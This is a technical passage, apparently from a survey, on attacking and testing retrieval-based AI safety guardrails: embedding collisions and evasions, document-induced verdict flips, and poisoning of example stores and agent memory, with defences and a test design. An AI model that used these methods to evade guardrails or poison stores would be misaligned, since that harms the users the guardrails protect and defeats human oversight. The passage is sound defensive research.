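| Several encoders | No | EONs rarely transferred, but cache collisions often did |
| Reranking | Not in the EON study, but Song and colleagues attacked a reranker directly | Stopped nearly all EONs; failed against the direct attack |
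| Token-level matching | Yes | EONs kept the top result 11–23% of the time |
| Perplexity filter | Yes | Failed against fluent collisions |
| Gibberish classifier | No | Caught every text EON |
| Secret salt | No | Most cache collisions still worked |
| Renormalisation | No | Largely undid the effect of known magic words |

**Several encoders.** A guardrail could search with two or more encoders and act only on entries that all of them find. The low transfer rate of EONs seems to support this, but Gupta and colleagues never optimised an EON for two encoders at once, which an attacker with copies of both could try. Cache collisions transferred much better, with match rates of 50% to 87% between four small encoders. Part of this difference may be due to how success was measured, since a cache collision only has to exceed a threshold for one target, while an EON has to keep the right entry ahead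 of all others.

Encoders with similar designs also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second encoder helps less than it would if the errors were independent. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, collisions transferred best between encoders with similar architectures and training. Against evasion, the rule should be reversed so that the guardrail acts on an entry if any encoder finds it. The attacker then has to evade all the encoders, but there will be more irrelevant matches and probably more false refusals.

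**Reranking.** A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved entry and sorts the entries again. Gupta and colleagues used one to sort the top 100 results of the embedding search. On a collection of scientific documents, adding the reranker reduced the share of EONs that kept the natural query's top result from 53% to 3%. In the intent task, it reduced that share from 89% to 2%, but also reduced accuracy on natural queries from 94% to 59%. The EONs targeted only the embedding search.

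Song and colleagues had already shown that an attacker with full knowledge of a reranker can manipulate its rankings. The system they attacked found 1,000 candidates by keyword, then sorted them with a model that read the query and each sentence together. They inserted colliding sentences into articles that ranked between 900 and 1,000. Half of the articles with nonsense sentences rose into the top ten, as did 12% of those with fluent ones. The reranker dates from 2019, so a current one may do better, but reranking alone doesn't prevent collisions.

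A reranker also can't restore an entry that the search missed. If an evasion pushes the relevant unsafe examples out of the first 100 results, the reranker doesn't receive them.

Some search systems keep one embedding per token and compare the query's tokens with the entry's tokens, so an attacker can't succeed by imitating a single vector. Gupta and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on one such system, ColBERTv2, by building new EONs that targeted its way of comparing queries. The attack mostly failed. It preserved the natural query's top result 23% of the time in the intent task and 11% to 19% in the others.

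Token-level matching is therefore the best-supported remedy against EONs, but the evidence is limited. The attack was a random search with a fixed budget, and a stronger method might do better. In the intent task, ColBERTv2 also handled only 62% of natural queries correctly, compared with 90% to 94% for the ordinary encoders. Nobody tested it on a readable harmful request written to avoid matching unsafe examples.

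**Fluency checks.** Optimised text often looks like gibberish, so a perplexity filter can catch some of it by blocking text to which a language model assigns low probability. When Song and colleagues set such a filter to catch 90% of their nonsense collisions, it also blocked between 0% and 5% of real text, depending on the task. To catch 90% of their fluent collisions, it had to block between 14% and 95% of real text.

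*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar results for a perplexity filter tested against four semantic-cache attacks that also optimised for low perplexity. The attacks produced a false match 80% to 97% of the time without the filter and 65% to 97% of the time with it.

The gibberish classifier in the EON study caught every text EON and flagged only 1% to 4% of the natural queries. An operator could add such a classifier to defend against EONs in their present form. Gupta and colleagues note, however, that they did not try to produce natural-looking EONs, and they leave open whether this is possible.

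Zhang and colleagues added a secret salt, a string of five random tokens, to every text before embedding it. If the salt leaks, it is easy to replace, unlike an example store. It reduced the rate of false matches by at most 21 percentage points, from a starting rate above 80%. Most false matches therefore remained, even though the attackers hadn't adapted their suffixes to the salt.

LaCache checks the response as well as the query, because an attacker controls the query completely but the LLM's response only indirectly. Before LaCache returns a stored answer, a small LLM writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new question, and LaCache compares them with the start of the stored one. Attackers who knew about this check got past it in 0 of 200 attempts with one method and 4 of 200 with another. When they asked for a correct answer first and the malicious content afterwards, 17%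 of attempts succeeded.

A guardrail can also check responses, but this would help less than it does against the cache attack, where the malicious answer has to look right to a victim who asked something else. In a jailbreak, the attacker reads the answer, so they can ask for it in an unusual form or with a magic word attached.

Nearly all these tests concern collisions. Renormalisation is the only remedy in the table that was tested against words chosen to move a text away from its paraphrases, and that test wasn't adaptive. A guardrail could also flag queries that lie far from every stored entry, safe or unsafe. This would catch some evasions, but it would also flag harmless requests on new subjects and miss harmful requests that land among the safe entries.

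## How much do the retrieved examples change the verdict?

Rewording a query can change which examples a guardrail retrieves, but this helps the attacker only if the label changes too, which depends on the verdict model. A tester can measure the examples' effect by giving the verdict model the same query with different retrieved examples and counting how often the label changes.

### Harmless documents that change the label

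Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the user's question before the LLM answers. A guardrail that checks this combined prompt also takes the documents as input. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (October 2025) examines how this affects five guardrails. Three are versions of Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe content. The other two are gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, general-purpose open models from OpenAI that the researchers prompted to act as guardrails.

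The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries and added the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each. They then calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = (queries whose label differs with and without the documents) / (all queries)

This measure needs no correct labels, so it is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether the new label is better or worse. They therefore also counted negative flips, in which a correct label becomes wrong.

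When the guardrails checked queries, adding the retrieved documents flipped an average of 10.9% of verdicts. On average, 72% of these flips were negative, meaning that the guardrail flagged a harmful query when it saw the query alone but passed it when it also saw the documents. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with a flip rate of 24%, and 90% of its flips were negative. To test response checks, the researchers kept each response the same and changed only whether the guardrail saw the documents. The flip rate averaged 8.4%, and 64% of the 150 flips they checked by hand were negative.

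The documents seem to push labels towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless queries from tests of excessive refusal, the flip rate for queries was about 14%, but only a third of the flips were negative. One document caused many flips, and further documents added few. Random passages also caused flips, fewer than relevant passages did in three of the guardrails that checked queries and more in the other two.

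Retrieved documents can similarly affect the models that guardrails protect. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions without retrieved documents and 9.2% with them. Even when the retrieved documents were safe, the rate was 7.9%.

Two attempts to fix the guardrails had little effect. Having gpt-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for responses. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate for all five on responses, but for only three on queries. It also made a larger share of the query flips negative for four of the five.

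This study shows that a verdict model can react to nearby text that has no bearing on the right answer. The documents were there to help the protected model, so the guardrails should have ignored them. A guardrail's own examples, however, are meant to influence the verdict, and a flip rate of zero would mean they were useless. The study therefore doesn't show how often such examples would change a label.

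### Telling flips from noise

Some verdict models give different labels to the same input on repeated runs. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this in seven LLM-based safety judges, which label a chatbot's replies much as an output guardrail does. They ran most of the judges three times on identical input and counted how often the three labels weren't all the same. This "noise floor" ranged from 0.3% to 4.8%, even with the judges set to vary as little as possible.

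Zhou and colleagues then added a fixed passage around each reply without altering the reply itself. One passage turned 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" labels into "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. No passage flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's labels, which is below its noise floor of 1.5%. DeepSeek's highest flip rate was 3.5%, but its noise floor was 4.8%, so they drew no conclusion about its flips.

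The direction of the flips also helps separate an effect from noise. For GPT-4o-mini, 58 labels went from unsafe to safe and 2 went the other way. Random variation would produce roughly equal numbers, and McNemar's test, a standard paired test, gives the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance. Noise could account for part of the lowest flip rate for queries in the Wikipedia study, about 3%, but is very unlikely to explain Llama Guard 4's 24%.

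Zhou and colleagues also switched GPT-4o-mini to a grading prompt that told it to disregard tone and framing, and the flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. A tester therefore has to repeat the measurement whenever the operator changes the verdict model or its prompt.

### Class-RAG with matched, mismatched and reversed examples

Chen and colleagues changed the examples that the guardrail Class-RAG retrieves. As described earlier, adding better-matched examples to its library raised its score on the I2P++ image prompts. They also tested it with no examples, and on a second outside dataset, Unsafe Diffusion.

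| Examples in the prompt | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four from the original library | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| None | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Four from the library with added examples | 0.791 | 0.985 |

On both datasets, poorly matched examples did worse than none. (The gap may be even wider than it looks, because Class-RAG learned from prompts with four examples and a prompt with none was unfamiliar to it.)

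Better-matched examples improved the guardrail's scores without any change to its trained weights, so the improvement also shows how much the guardrail depends on retrieval. An attacker who keeps those examples out of the results removes the improvement, and may leave the guardrail worse off than it would be with no retrieval step. The scores are for whole datasets, so we can't tell from them how many individual attacks would succeed.

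A few entries can have a large effect. Adding 212 examples, about 3% of the size of the original library, raised the I2P++ score to 0.548 and produced more than half of the total gain.

Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. Class-RAG then changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. Misleading examples would apparently be much more likely to make this guardrail block a harmless request than let a harmful one through. But the test prompts resembled the guardrail's training data, and it might be easier to mislead about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

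### Verdict models that keep to their training

Chen and colleagues trained their model to use examples. General-purpose models often rely on them less. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested 13 safety judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They wrote prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, and gave the judges no explanation, the correct explanation, or one from another prompt. Correct explanations raised F1 scores by 0.06 on average, while irrelevant ones did little harm. The effect varied by judge, with a gain of 0.09 for GPT-OSS and a slight loss for Qwen3.

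The judges were more resistant to changes of policy. New definitions of "unsafe" should have changed over 15% of their labels, but only about 5% changed. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but named the categories "1" and "2" instead of safe and unsafe, the judges changed more than twice as many labels. They had evidently understood the definitions, but their safety training made them less likely to change their labels.

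These judges received explanations and policies, not labelled examples, but a guardrail built on a similar model could have the same problem. If so, an operator could add examples of a new threat to the store without changing the verdicts.

### Discarding irrelevant entries

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane with and without its Retrieval Critic, the step that discards irrelevant entries. They used two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench for chatbots and AgentHarm for agents that use tools. Without the critic, the F1 score fell from 93.4 to 91.7 (out of 100) on HarmBench and from 82.2 to 78.6 on AgentHarm. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 9.1% to 12.7%.

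Another experiment, with a later version of Membrane, started with the verdict model alone and added one component at a time. The score on HarmBench rose from 60.5 with no stored entries to 91.0 with every component except the critic. Adding the critic raised the score by another 1.0 on HarmBench, but by only 0.1 on AgentHarm. The verdict model therefore depends heavily on the store, but irrelevant entries hurt its performance only modestly.

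Running the critic raises the average time per query on HarmBench from 2.3 to 12.9 seconds. It might be more useful against an attacker who knows about the retrieval step, because the attacks in these tests weren't designed to make the guardrail retrieve misleading entries. But such an attacker could also try to mislead the critic.

### An experiment that replaces the retrieved set

None of these studies covers the whole range from helpful to harmful examples, but a tester can do so with one controlled experiment. The tester bypasses the search and hands chosen entries straight to the verdict model, keeping the query, the prompt and the blocking threshold fixed. Each query goes through five times:

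| Retrieved set | What it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Relevant entries whose labels a person has checked | The verdict with ideal retrieval |
| Random | Entries drawn at random from the store | The harm from irrelevant entries |
| Empty | Nothing | The verdict model's own judgement |
| Opposite-label | The correct entries with labels and explanations reversed | How far the verdict follows the labels |
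| Worst-case | The entries most likely to cause an error on this query | The harm from a successful attack on retrieval |

To find the worst case, the tester tries many sets of entries and keeps the one that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction. If the assumed attacker can change only the query, the tester should use only entries already in the store. If the assumed attacker is a contributor or an insider, the tester can also write new entries. A weak search will make the guardrail look safer than it is.

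The tester should also run the guardrail with its normal search to see how close it comes to ideal retrieval. Some identical inputs should be repeated to measure how much the verdict varies when nothing has changed.

Here are invented results for three guardrails. Each figure is the share of harmful queries that the guardrail labels safe.

| Retrieved set | Guardrail A | Guardrail B | Guardrail C |
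|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Random | 38% | 23% | 20% |
| Empty | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Opposite-label | 85% | 30% | 20% |
| Worst-case | 97% | 45% | 20% |

Guardrail A's verdicts depend heavily on the retrieved examples. Correct examples cut its miss rate from 30% to 4%, but the worst ones raise it to 97%. Guardrail B is less affected by its examples, whether they are good or bad.

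Guardrail C's verdicts don't depend on the retrieved examples. An attacker therefore can't change them through retrieval, but retrieval doesn't improve them either, and adding entries to the store won't correct C's errors. If the tester reported only flip rates, C would look like the most robust of the three, although it misses five times as many harmful queries as A when retrieval works well.

Which guardrail is best depends on how often attackers succeed in changing retrieval. Let q be the share of harmful queries for which the attacker achieves the worst case, and suppose that retrieval is ideal for the rest. Then

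misses = (1 − q) · (misses with correct entries) + q · (misses with worst-case entries)

The share of queries missed is 4% + 93% · q for A, 8% + 37% · q for B, and always 20% for C. A misses the fewest queries if q is below about 7%, B if it is between 7% and 32%, and C if it is higher. If nearly every attacker is well informed, q could be close to 1, and the operator would do better to switch retrieval off.

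The tester needs a second table for harmless queries because their results can be very different from those for harmful queries, as they were when Chen and colleagues reversed Class-RAG's labels.

### The worst case for each design

With a **similarity threshold** and a store of attacks only, the worst case needs no experiment, because the retrieved set determines the label completely.

A **vote** can tolerate some bad entries. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved how many. Suppose the winning label has s₁ votes among the k neighbours and the other label has s₂. An attacker who adds, changes or removes one stored entry can at most turn one vote for the winner into a vote for the other label, which narrows the gap by two. If ties go against the winner, the label is certain to stay the same as long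 as

number of altered entries ≤ ⌈(s₁ − s₂) / 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 13 neighbours, of which 10 are unsafe and 3 are safe, the limit is ⌈3.5⌉ − 1 = 3. After three changes the vote is 7 to 6 and the query is still unsafe, but a fourth change can reverse the result.

This guarantee assumes that the query stays the same, but an attacker who rewords it may replace all 13 neighbours at once. It also assumes that every vote counts equally, but kNNGuard weights each vote by 1/d, where d is the neighbour's distance from the query. Twelve unsafe neighbours at distance 0.2 have a total weight of 60, while one safe neighbour at distance 0.01 has a weight of 100. The unsafe share is then 60/160, or 0.375, and the vote favours "safe".

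A **language model that reads the examples** has no such formula, but it can disregard misleading ones. In the label-reversal test, Class-RAG still flagged nearly 88% of the unsafe prompts it had flagged before, whereas a plain vote would have followed the reversed labels.

A language model reads the wording of the retrieved entries, which a threshold or a vote doesn't use. If a stored example or its explanation contains a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, that entry alone could decide the verdict. Membrane's prompt presents stored entries as background information without authority over the verdict, which may reduce this risk but can't rule it out. A tester should therefore try one worst-case entry with only misleading examples and another that also contains instructions. The results should be reported separately because an operator can fix misleading examples by correcting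 labels, while embedded instructions require changes to how the verdict model handles stored text.

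## What can an attacker do with write access to the example store?

An attacker with write access can add entries to the store, and often relabel or delete existing ones too. In the experiment described above, the tester hands worst-case entries straight to the verdict model, but an attacker who plants an entry depends on the search to deliver it. The entry has to get into the store, come up in the search for the queries the attacker cares about, and then change the verdict. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, set out the same conditions for planted memories in AI assistants. As a formula,

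success rate = P(stored) · P(retrieved, if stored) · P(verdict changes, if retrieved)

Suppose an insider writes directly to the database, so every entry is stored. If the search returns the entry for 10% of the target queries and the entry changes 30% of those verdicts, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. An attack whose entries are rarely stored but always change the verdict once stored could also succeed 3% of the time, but the operator would need a different fix. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore measured each stage separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the planted memory in only 15 of 200 tests of one type, so an end-to-end test would have revealed little about what it does with such memories.

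### Wrong labels, misleading examples and hidden instructions

The simplest entry an attacker can plant is a mislabelled one, such as a request for malware stored as "safe". A reviewer can catch it by relabelling the text without seeing the stored label.

Correctly labeled entries can also mislead the guardrail. For example, "safe" is the right label for a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but a dozen such questions placed close to a harmful request about toxic gas could outvote the unsafe examples there. A reviewer who checks entries one at a time won't find an error, because each label is correct. Checking labels still helps because it limits attackers to correct ones, and *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) points out that such attackers are weaker than those who can use any label.

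If a language model reads the entries, their wording also matters, and a subtle error may be worse than a blatant one. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice questions with corrupted documents and found that moderate contradictions could do more damage than obvious ones. A model's accuracy without documents didn't reliably predict how well it performed with corrupted ones.

An attacker can also plant an entry that contains an instruction to the verdict model. Filters for injected instructions exist, but many genuine entries in a guardrail's store are jailbreaks, which are full of instructions. A filter strict enough to catch the planted entry might therefore reject many of the genuine ones.

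### Origins in document search and agent memory

Researchers first developed this kind of store poisoning against chatbots that search documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) picked questions, chose a wrong answer for each, and added five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468. One part of each planted text matched the question so that the search would return it, and another part made the false claim. The chatbot gave the chosen answer 97% of the time, even though the attacker couldn't read the collection, query the chatbot's LLM or inspect the encoder. A later attack, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), outperformed existing attacks with a single text per question.

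Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, applied the method to LLM agents that look up examples of past tasks. Those examples are more like the entries in a guardrail's store than encyclopaedia articles are. The attacker also controls a short trigger phrase in the query. The researchers optimised this phrase so that any query containing it lands in a separate region, far from ordinary entries and close to the planted ones. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the search returned planted examples 82% of the time and the full attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary queries fell by less than 1%.

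AgentPoison is the better model for a jailbreak, because the same person writes the stored entry and the later query. That person can store a text as "safe" and then send nearly the same text, without having to guess what will be retrieved. Making a guardrail refuse other people's requests is harder, because the attacker has to predict what they will ask. Pulipaka and colleagues dealt with this by rewording each planted memory to raise its average cosine similarity to a list of likely queries, which didn't require access to the store.

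*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted one poisoned observation in each of 155 task sequences and followed it through five newer memory systems. All five were vulnerable, and tailoring the poisoned text to the memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%.

All these attacks targeted assistants and agents that use stored text to do a task. A guardrail's verdict model has a narrower task, and its builders can instruct it to treat stored entries as untrusted.

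### Membrane's poisoning test

The most direct evidence on guardrails comes from Membrane, whose "cells" pair conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar one. Choi and colleagues filled its store from 80 harmful requests and their 80 harmless counterparts, then poisoned it at rates of 10% and 20%.

The black-box attacker controls the feedback Membrane learns from but can't see its internals, so every planted cell goes through the normal learning process. The white-box attacker knows the exact cell format and writes cells directly into the store. Each attacker tried to make the guardrail refuse harmless requests in some runs and accept harmful ones in others.

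| Attacker | Poison rate | False refusals, when these were the goal | Poison retrieved | Attack success, when this was the goal | Poison retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.8% | – | 2.1% | – |
| Black-box | 10% | 10.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Black-box | 20% | 15.4% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| White-box | 10% | 22.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| White-box | 20% | 32.1% | 9.2% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
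| White-box, unvetted cells at weight 0.1 | 10% | 10.0% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| White-box, unvetted cells at weight 0.1 | 20% | 10.8% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |

Attack success barely changed, but false refusals tripled in the worst case. The Retrieval Critic, the step that discards irrelevant cells, removed only 33% to 44% of the poisoned cells that were retrieved.

In the last two rows, no poison reached the verdict model, yet the false refusal rate at the 10% poison rate differed from the clean rate by 0.8 points. That difference is a rough estimate of the noise, so the rise in attack success from 2.1% to 2.5% is too small to distinguish from noise.

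Choi and colleagues describe the retrieval figures as shares of result sets, but they are probably shares of retrieved cells. False refusals rose by 21 points at a 20% poison rate, which is hard to explain if only 9.2% of result sets contained a poisoned cell. Membrane retrieves five cells per query, so if 9.2% of retrieved cells were poisoned, up to 46% of queries could have retrieved one. By the same calculation, up to a third of the harmful queries in the white-box run at 20% retrieved a poisoned cell. That would make the unchanged attack success rate more impressive.

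Choi and colleagues credit the guard prompt, which presents cells as background without authority over the verdict. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't prevent the extra false refusals. The verdict model's safety training may also have contributed. When researchers reversed the labels in Class-RAG, as described earlier, its verdicts also moved towards "unsafe" far more easily than towards "safe".

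The harmful requests in this test were probably also easy to catch. Only 2.1% got through without poison, compared with up to 22.3% in Membrane's main tests, where the hardest attack used persuasion. A planted cell is more likely to change the verdict on a request that is already borderline for the model.

The study leaves out an attacker who has the guard prompt as well as write access. Such an attacker could write the "allow" side of a cell to exploit the prompt's exact wording. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this omission and argue that the case calls for access control and monitoring. The attacker is plausible, though, because the paper's appendix gives the prompt templates, and anyone who can write to the store of a standard Membrane installation could read them.

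The test also covers only insertions, but an insider could delete useful cells instead. Filling the empty store raised Membrane's F1 score on HarmBench by about 33 points, so deleting every cell would presumably undo that gain. Filling the store with junk might also do harm, because the software rejects new cells once the store holds 200.

### Why a low weight restores normal behaviour

Membrane ranks cells by similarity multiplied by a weight w. It rescales the cosine similarity c to run from 0 to 1, so

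score = w · (1 + c) / 2

A vetted cell has w = 1, so it scores 0.5 even if its embedding is unrelated to the query (c = 0). An unvetted cell with w = 0.1 scores at most 0.1, even when it matches the query perfectly. It can enter the results only if the store has too few vetted cells to fill them, or if the vetted cells point almost directly away from the query, with c below −0.8.

A weight of 0.1 therefore works much like removing unvetted cells from the search. It stops the white-box attack, but a genuine new cell that bypasses the learning process also has no effect until someone vets it. This delay is a drawback because operators add a retrieval step largely for fast updates.

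The weight depends on a reliable record of where each cell came from. It also gives no protection against the black-box attacker, because cells added through the normal learning process keep full weight.

### The poison rate of the whole store is misleading

In Membrane's test, attack success didn't rise even when poison made up as much as 20% of the store. In PoisonedRAG, the five texts planted for a question made up about 0.0002% of the collection, and the attack nearly always worked. The systems differ in many ways, but the overall poisoning rate is clearly a poor predictor of success by itself. Success depends on how many planted entries lie near the target query relative to clean ones.

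Suppose the search returns the k nearest entries. For m planted entries to appear among them, all m must be closer to the query than the (k − m + 1)th-nearest clean entry. With k = 5, a single planted entry only has to be closer than the fifth-nearest clean entry. To fill all five places, the attacker needs five entries closer than the nearest clean one.

The same number of insertions can therefore be harmless in a crowded region of the store but determine the results in an empty one. Suppose five of a store's 10,000 entries are poisoned, a rate of 0.05%. If those five lie closest to the target query and are the only entries retrieved, all the results are poisoned. If 2,000 entries are poisoned but lie too far from the query to be retrieved, none of the results are.

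*MemPoison* (2026) tests an attack on agents in which one poisoned record sits among as many as 7,000 benign ones. With one to four poisoned records among 8,000, the agent's accuracy on ordinary queries stayed at about 0.9, so an operator who watched only for a general drop in performance would be unlikely to notice the attack.

A few relevant clean entries can make memory poisoning much less likely to succeed. In a small experiment reported in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried to make a hospital agent return another patient's data. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. Starting with six correct records, two of them about the patient in question, cut the rates to 6.7% and 0%.

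The experiment used 50 wordings of the attack but only one pair of patients. The search also compared texts by counting character edits instead of using embeddings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Still, the result suggests that an attacker would target subjects on which the store has few entries, which almost by definition include new threats.

A tester should choose the target queries first and place the planted entries near them, because spreading them evenly over the store simulates a careless attacker. The tester should also report how many of the k results were poisoned for each query.

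### How many insertions can a vote survive?

Under the voting guarantee explained earlier, each altered entry can narrow the gap between the two labels by at most two votes. If 9 of a harmful query's 11 nearest neighbours are labelled "unsafe" and 2 are labelled "safe", the gap is seven votes, so an attacker would have to alter at least four entries to flip the result.

Each "safe" entry that the attacker inserts very close to the query pushes out the farthest neighbour, which in the worst case is unsafe:

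9–2 → 8–3 → 7–4 → 6–5 → 5–6

The verdict survives three insertions but not necessarily a fourth.

The worst case doesn't always occur, because an attacker who can only insert entries cannot choose which neighbour drops out. If the two safe neighbours are the farthest away, the first two insertions replace safe votes with safe votes. Five insertions then leave the verdict unchanged. A tester with a copy of the store can work out exactly how many insertions it takes to change the verdict for each query in the test. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents a method that, for most inputs, either proves a nearest-neighbour prediction robust or finds a set of changes that breaks it.

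The guarantee is better when neighbours mostly agree, which depends on the encoder. Jia and colleagues used embeddings from CLIP, a large pretrained encoder, on a set of small colour photographs with 500 poisoned examples, and raised the share of provably correct predictions by 43%. An operator could make a guardrail more robust by choosing an encoder that separates safe and unsafe texts well.

Three insertions are still easy for an attacker with write access. The guarantee also assumes a fixed query. An attacker who writes both the entries and the query can make the original 9–2 vote irrelevant by planting entries in an empty region and rewording the query to land among them, as in AgentPoison.

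### A guarantee when a language model reads the entries

The voting guarantee doesn't extend to a language model that reads all the entries together, because one entry alone could decide the verdict. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by having the model read the retrieved passages in separate groups and produce an answer for each, so a malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. A further step combines the answers and limits how much each can contribute.

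They mainly studied the case of one malicious passage among ten. On a set of questions about current events, their system answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained. The ordinary system had no such guarantee for any question. Their system also reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

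A guardrail could use the same idea more simply, because its only answers are "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose the verdict model runs on the query 11 times, each time with a different retrieved example, and returns "unsafe" 9 times. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, each planted entry can replace only one example and flip at most one vote. That shrinks the gap by at most two, so the 9–2 majority again holds after three insertions, even if the planted entries contain instructions.

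This would take 11 runs of the model per query, and the model could no longer compare safe and unsafe examples side by side, as the model in Class-RAG does. None of the work on certified retrieval described here measures how much accuracy a guardrail would lose.

Reading entries separately can't help when most of them are bad. Xiang and colleagues say a robust answer is possible only if useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones, but AgentPoison can fill the whole result set with planted examples. Stating the poisoned share as a percentage can make a test look harsher than it is. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method with provable guarantees, retrieves eight texts by default and poisons 20% of them, which rounds down to one.

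### Do provenance checks, signatures and anomaly filters help?

Since no guarantee covers an attacker who controls most of the results, operators also try to keep bad entries out of the store. They can record who wrote each entry, require a cryptographic signature, or reject entries that look unusual.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, tested this kind of attack on agents. The attacker has taken over a component that is allowed to write to the agent's memory, such as a plugin. It adds notes implying that a required safety check was already done, so the agent skips the check. Rahman and Kim ran 300 trials per model with notes reworded to avoid suspicious phrases.

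| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% |
| Anomaly filter | 85% | 85% | 43% |
| Wording filter | 99% | 99% | 43% |

Signatures made no difference because the hijacked component signs its forgeries correctly, and signatures don't prove that an entry's label is right, only who wrote it. This result was largely predictable from the experiment's assumptions. Signatures still protect against an attacker who reaches the database without a signing key, as Membrane's white-box attacker would.

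The anomaly filter measured how many words a note shared with the agent's ordinary notes. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286 and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could separate them. A filter based on embeddings might do better, but a guardrail's store normally contains bizarre text because people write jailbreaks in strange ways.

The wording filter stopped every forgery that wasn't reworded. It also prevented about a third of the agent's legitimate work, because genuine notes sometimes contained the same phrases.

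Rahman and Kim's solution keeps a tamper-evident log of the checks that ran, which only trusted code can write to. The agent may skip a check only if the log shows that the check already ran. The attack failed in all 900 trials with reworded notes. A guardrail can't copy this directly, because whether a request is harmful is a judgement that no log of events can confirm. But a log could confirm that two named reviewers approved an entry. An attacker would then have to fool or bribe both reviewers, or get hold of their accounts.

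Checks that look at one entry at a time can also miss attacks that depend on several entries or on a later task. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten LLMs on 1,227 cases of poisoned agent memory in *MemPoison*, a benchmark that shares its name with the attack above. In some cases, one entry was openly harmful. In others, several harmless-looking entries did damage only in combination, or an entry had no effect until a certain kind of task came up. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

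| Defence | All cases | One harmful entry | Several entries combined | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Lower rank for unreliable sources | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Anomaly filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check before storage | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| All three | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check was the best of the three single defences overall and nearly eliminated damage from openly harmful entries. It let through far more of the other two types, because those entries look harmless when they are added. A guardrail would have the same problem with examples that are correctly labelled but misleading.

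Combining all three defences cut the rate to 10.7% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks. But this was a static test, with cases fixed in advance. The wording filter that Rahman and Kim tested also looked excellent until an attacker adapted to it.

Operators can also repair a poisoned store afterwards. When Gao and colleagues removed the poison from the retrieved entries, 89% to 96% of the corrupted responses became clean again, but they knew which entries to remove. An operator who suspects a wrong verdict can delete the retrieved entries one by one and see whether the verdict changes. If four planted entries support the same wrong verdict, though, deleting any one may not change it. The operator should therefore also try deleting suspicious entries in groups, such as all those from one contributor or one week.

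Grouping entries by contributor works only if the record identifies who supplied their content. When a guardrail adds entries automatically, the recorded author of a bad entry may be the guardrail's own software, which created it as designed from material an attacker supplied.

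## Can an attacker make the guardrail learn the wrong lesson?

Some guardrails learn from the attacks they receive, so anyone can influence what goes into the example store by sending attacks, even without being able to edit it. Protecting the store from direct edits doesn't prevent this.

This kind of learning can be fast. Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent with empty stores and let it learn only from its own misses. After about 90 attack prompts, the input check's detection rate had risen from 3.3% to 80%. One person can easily send 90 prompts, and so could supply most of what a new guardrail learns. The adaptive tests of GuardrailAgent covered rewording and prompt injection, but not attempts to mislead this learning.

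### The update loop

A guardrail that learns from attacks repeats five steps:

- Detection: the system notices a possible attack in its traffic or in a user's report.
- Confirmation: a person or a model decides whether it really was one.
- Generalisation: a model turns the incident into an example or rule that should also cover similar attacks.
- Admission: the system decides whether to store the result.
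- Reuse: the search returns the new entry for later queries.

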